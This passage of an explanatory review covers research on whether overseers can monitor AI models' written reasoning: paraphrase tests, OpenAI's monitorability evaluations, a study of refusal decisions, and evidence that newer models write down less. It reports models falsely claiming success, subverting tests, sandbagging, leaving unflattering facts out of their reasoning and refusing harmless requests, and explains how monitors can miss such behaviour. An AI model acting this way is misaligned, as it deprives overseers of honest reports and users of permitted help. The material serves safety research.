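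Supervised training can also pass on an older model's habit of keeping harmful content out of its reasoning. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive it knows of for Claude. OpenAI's models can inherit habits in the same way, and Redwood Research warns that changes to the older models' reasoning may be very hard to find in retrospect. Later reinforcement learning won't necessarily remove an inherited habit. If avoiding a topic in the reasoning doesn't affect the answers, rating only the answers won't discourage it.

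A reader of Redwood's review suggested that any supervised training on reasoning might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, whichever model the examples came from. But a model trained without such examples might instead copy the style of ordinary answers, which would hardly be more revealing. The reader guessed that the effect is small if the supervised training comes first. Guan and colleagues, however, list deliberative alignment, which selects example reasoning partly for its content, among the methods whose effects could last through a full run of reinforcement learning.

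### Influence, completeness and readability

An "honest record" could mean that the reasoning affects the answer, that it includes everything important, or that a reader can understand it. Reasoning can have any of these properties without the others. Vestigial reasoning is readable but has no effect on the answer. If a model picks option D because the prompt says a professor chose it, then writes a plausible derivation of D without mentioning the professor, it omits the most important fact. Reasoning in French may be complete but is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

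An overseer doesn't need a complete record of a model's reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that can supply that fact can still follow the reasoning. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability, which requires only that the monitor can predict the property it is meant to detect.

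Reasoning can be monitorable without affecting the answer. A model might settle on a shortcut before it writes anything and then describe the shortcut in its reasoning. An overseer who read that description would learn about the shortcut, even though deleting the description wouldn't change the answer.

### The paraphrase test

Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview uses its reasoning in ways that people can't read. It replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and measured how well the model solved them. A private code like the one Branwen predicted would probably not survive rewording. The paraphrase didn't hurt the model's performance, so on these problems the benefit came from the text's meaning, not its exact wording.

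The test covers only mathematics, and it can't detect omissions, because a paraphrase of an incomplete account leaves out the same information. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of how it reasons, and cites studies that found many cases of models leaving unflattering information out of their reasoning.

Anthropic does defend a weaker claim, that if the reasoning doesn't legibly discuss some topic, the model is probably not using the reasoning to work through that topic in steps. Any thinking about it must then happen inside the network's computation for a single token, which limits how sophisticated it can be. For instance, if a model can do three dependent steps in that computation and a plan needs ten, it has to write down some intermediate results. The claim fits the evidence that Mythos Preview needs its written reasoning for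 hard problems. It does better on software tasks when it can reason for longer, and it can solve much longer mathematics problems with reasoning than without.

One exception is that Mythos Preview benefits slightly from meaningless filler, such as a repeated "1 2 3", in place of its reasoning. The model apparently uses the extra tokens for computation unrelated to their content. But this computation runs almost entirely in parallel, with no substantial chain of steps from one token to the next, so Anthropic considers it much weaker than ordinary reasoning.

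To hide a task from a monitor, a model has to be able to do the task without writing about it and also keep from mentioning it. A model that doesn't need to write about a task may mention it anyway. Anthropic gives the example of a model that is told a secret code and instructed never to reveal it, even in its reasoning. Keeping the code secret takes no complex thought, but it takes control over the text, which the model may lack. Monitoring protects least against tasks that need little step-by-step thinking, and Anthropic's example is subtle sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

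### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

OpenAI tests monitorability more broadly, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. To score a monitor, the researchers need to know what the model did, which they determine in three ways.

| Type of evaluation | Example | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A multiple-choice question, with and without a hint that a professor chose D | Signs that the hint influenced the answer |
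| Process | A question about the speed of a muon, for which experts listed three ways to reach the answer | Evidence that the model used one of them |
| Outcome-property | A programming task that is impossible to complete honestly, although the model's program passes the tests | Evidence that the model subverted the tests |

The score multiplies the monitor's true positive rate (the share of real cases it flags) by its true negative rate (the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone):

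**g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate**

A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor that is right about 99% of both kinds of case scores 0.98, however common the behaviour is. The same monitor would score 0.99 on F1, a more common measure, if half of the outputs showed the behaviour, but only about 0.66 if 1% did. F1 could therefore make a model look harder to monitor merely because it misbehaves less often.

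Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because researchers can't tell which individual answers the hint caused. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model without the hint guesses among four options, so it picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks that option 85% of the time. The hint caused 80/85, or 94%, of these choices. But the researchers observe only the rise from 25% to 85%, so they can conclude only that the hint caused at least 60/85, or 71%. They give the monitor full marks for true positives if it flags that minimum share. In this example, the monitor could miss a quarter of the choices the hint caused without losing points, so the score can be too high.

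Process evaluations are also one-sided because they have no reliable negative cases. A model that gives a wrong answer may still have used a valid method and made an arithmetic mistake. The researchers therefore set the true negative rate to 1 and measure only how often the monitor recognises a valid method behind a correct answer.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found most leading reasoning models of 2025 "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". A monitor that read only the reasoning did far better than one that read only the model's actions and answers, and longer reasoning usually made models easier to monitor. But results varied by task. Monitorability was very low on one test of whether a model sides with the user in judging a personal conflict. In another test, a missing tool or image made the task impossible, and the model sometimes falsely reported success with no sign of this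 in its reasoning. Guan and colleagues point out that such a lie is too simple to need reasoning. They also used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have helped OpenAI's own models score well.

An experiment with follow-up questions gives some support to the idea of reasoning as a private space. The researchers kept the original reasoning in the prompt and asked models, for example, whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. Reading the new reasoning improved the monitor's predictions more than reading only the new answers did, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

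### Monitorability during reinforcement learning

Guan and colleagues also measured monitorability at successive points in the training of two large models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. During this training, OpenAI applied no direct pressure to the style or content of the reasoning. Average monitorability rose at the start and then stayed mostly steady, although it dropped considerably for a while in the middle of the Codex run. It largely rose and fell with the amount of reasoning the models wrote. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning at this scale did not meaningfully degrade monitorability, but warned that much larger runs might.

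There were only two runs, and neither had a comparison run in which a rater read the reasoning. They support the claim that unrated reasoning can stay informative through a lot of training, but they don't show how much of that is due to leaving it unrated.

An apparent decline can also come from the measurement. In the o3 run, the score on the sandbagging test fell late in training. The test compares 30 answers given under an incentive to underperform to 30 given without one, and it originally counted every question on which the incentive seemed to have any effect. But if a model gives the wrong answer 20% of the time in both conditions, the difference between two such samples has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so about half of such questions will seem to show sandbagging by chance. The monitor then loses points for not finding it. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the answers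 to check whether there is a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score. With this correction, too few questions remained late in training to report a score, because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging.

### Do thinking tokens help with safety?

Measurements of monitorability don't show whether the reasoning affects the decision. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined this for decisions about whether to refuse a request. They gave thousands of requests to four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Some requests were harmful, and others were harmless ones that models tend to refuse by mistake.

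Whether the model would refuse or comply was largely predictable before it wrote any visible reasoning. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first reasoning token. It distinguished refusals from compliance in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, with both outcomes weighted equally. A classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance, so the predictive information was in the internal state.

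A prediction this early isn't a fault in itself, since many requests are easy to judge. The researchers therefore tested whether later reasoning could still change the outcome. They sampled eight pieces of reasoning for each request, cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and generated eight answers from each cut. If a share q of those answers are refusals, their disagreement is

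**4q(1 − q)**

This measure is 0 when all eight agree, about 0.44 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 for every model, as it would be if one of the eight differed at fewer than half of the cuts and all eight agreed at the rest. The decision rarely changed after that point, although the first fifth of the reasoning may have influenced it.

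Switching the reasoning off changed the majority decision for at most 30% of requests. Reasoning did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It made three models more likely to comply overall and gpt-oss-20b more likely to refuse.

The reasoning still often looks like deliberation. The researchers used other language models to mark each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the pieces of reasoning switched sides at least once. For each switch, the researchers generated 100 answers from the text before it and 100 from the text after it. Between 71% and 92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. When a switch did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the decision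 in the same direction as the text. The test can miss moderate effects, since a change from 50% to 60% refusals would typically not be significant with samples this size.

A user reading such reasoning could easily think the model weighed the request and changed its mind, when the outcome had been settled near the start. This makes the reasoning a less reliable account of how the model decided, but it may still be useful for monitoring, because text that follows a settled decision can still report it correctly. Ri and colleagues also cite work on ordinary reasoning tasks in which the model's early internal state predicts its answers to easy questions much better than its answers to hard ones. That agrees with Anthropic's view that reasoning is most informative when the model needs it. The study by Ri and colleagues doesn't cover the largest models or behaviour such as deception, and it doesn't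 compare rated with unrated reasoning.

Ri and colleagues tested six methods of training models on examples of safety reasoning, and none consistently gave the reasoning more influence over the model's decision. One method cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B complied with harmful requests from 87% to 31%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6% to 45%.

### Newer models write down less

The evidence from 2026 is less reassuring than OpenAI's two training runs. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. It also found that better pretraining and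 some architecture changes let models solve more problems without written reasoning. Neither ability is a direct measure of monitorability, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The UK's AI Security Institute has seen a similar trend in its pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated.

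GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case so far. A review of its system card, *astra is hard to monitor*, quotes OpenAI as reporting that the model was less monitorable than earlier ones. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to direct pressure on the reasoning or to the model's architecture. According to the review, intelligence probably does not explain all of the decline, which was larger than the earlier trend suggested. Korbak also said that monitors that read both the reasoning and the model's actions still worked reliably. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such changes.

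If Korbak is right, a model's reasoning can become less informative even when no rater puts pressure on it. Overseers may then learn little from the reasoning even if the model has no incentive to disguise it, because a more capable model needs to write less. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the better a base model predicts text, the more the finished model can accomplish without written reasoning. Every developer tries to improve that prediction, so the pressure towards less written reasoning would exist even if a company kept its raters from seeing any of it.

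### Is it worth leaving the reasoning unrated?

OpenAI argues that monitoring a model's reasoning already works well enough to be useful. Guan and colleagues explain that the company uses it to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour in its leading models and in agents it uses internally, and therefore aims to avoid strong direct pressure on the reasoning. Reading the reasoning can also show whether a model has identified a task as a test, which its actions may not reveal. Korbak and colleagues accept that monitors will miss some misbehaviour, but recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

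Developers who leave reasoning unrated give up a way to correct it when it is unsound or harmful. They may also choose to use more computation to keep models monitorable. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being much easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation and is slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each model in that comparison only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

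Redwood Research thinks that the effects of answer ratings on reasoning, and habits inherited from earlier models, may well matter more than the small amount of reasoning that OpenAI accidentally graded. It therefore considers it a mistake for activists or company staff to focus too much on preventing training on the reasoning, because that might not be enough to keep models monitorable. This doesn't mean that rating the reasoning is harmless. In the chat experiments of Bhaskar and colleagues, rating only the answers produced answers that were just as good. Where that holds, leaving the reasoning unrated has little downside, even if it solves only part of the problem.

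If other pressures make reasoning less informative anyway, a developer might do better to push in the opposite direction. *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's own output, a measure of how much knowing the reasoning helps to predict the answer. For a given request it is

**E[log π(y|x, z) − log π(y|x)]**

If a model refuses a request half the time and its reasoning always determines whether it refuses, the reasoning contributes log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the mutual-information reward. If the reasoning has no bearing on the decision, it contributes nothing. The researchers tested this reward on three models whose reasoning they had made less monitorable in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. The reward needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. But it depends on the reasoning, z, so a developer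 who uses it is no longer rating only the answer. Mutual information also doesn't require that a person can read the reasoning, since a private code that perfectly predicted the answer would score as well as plain English.
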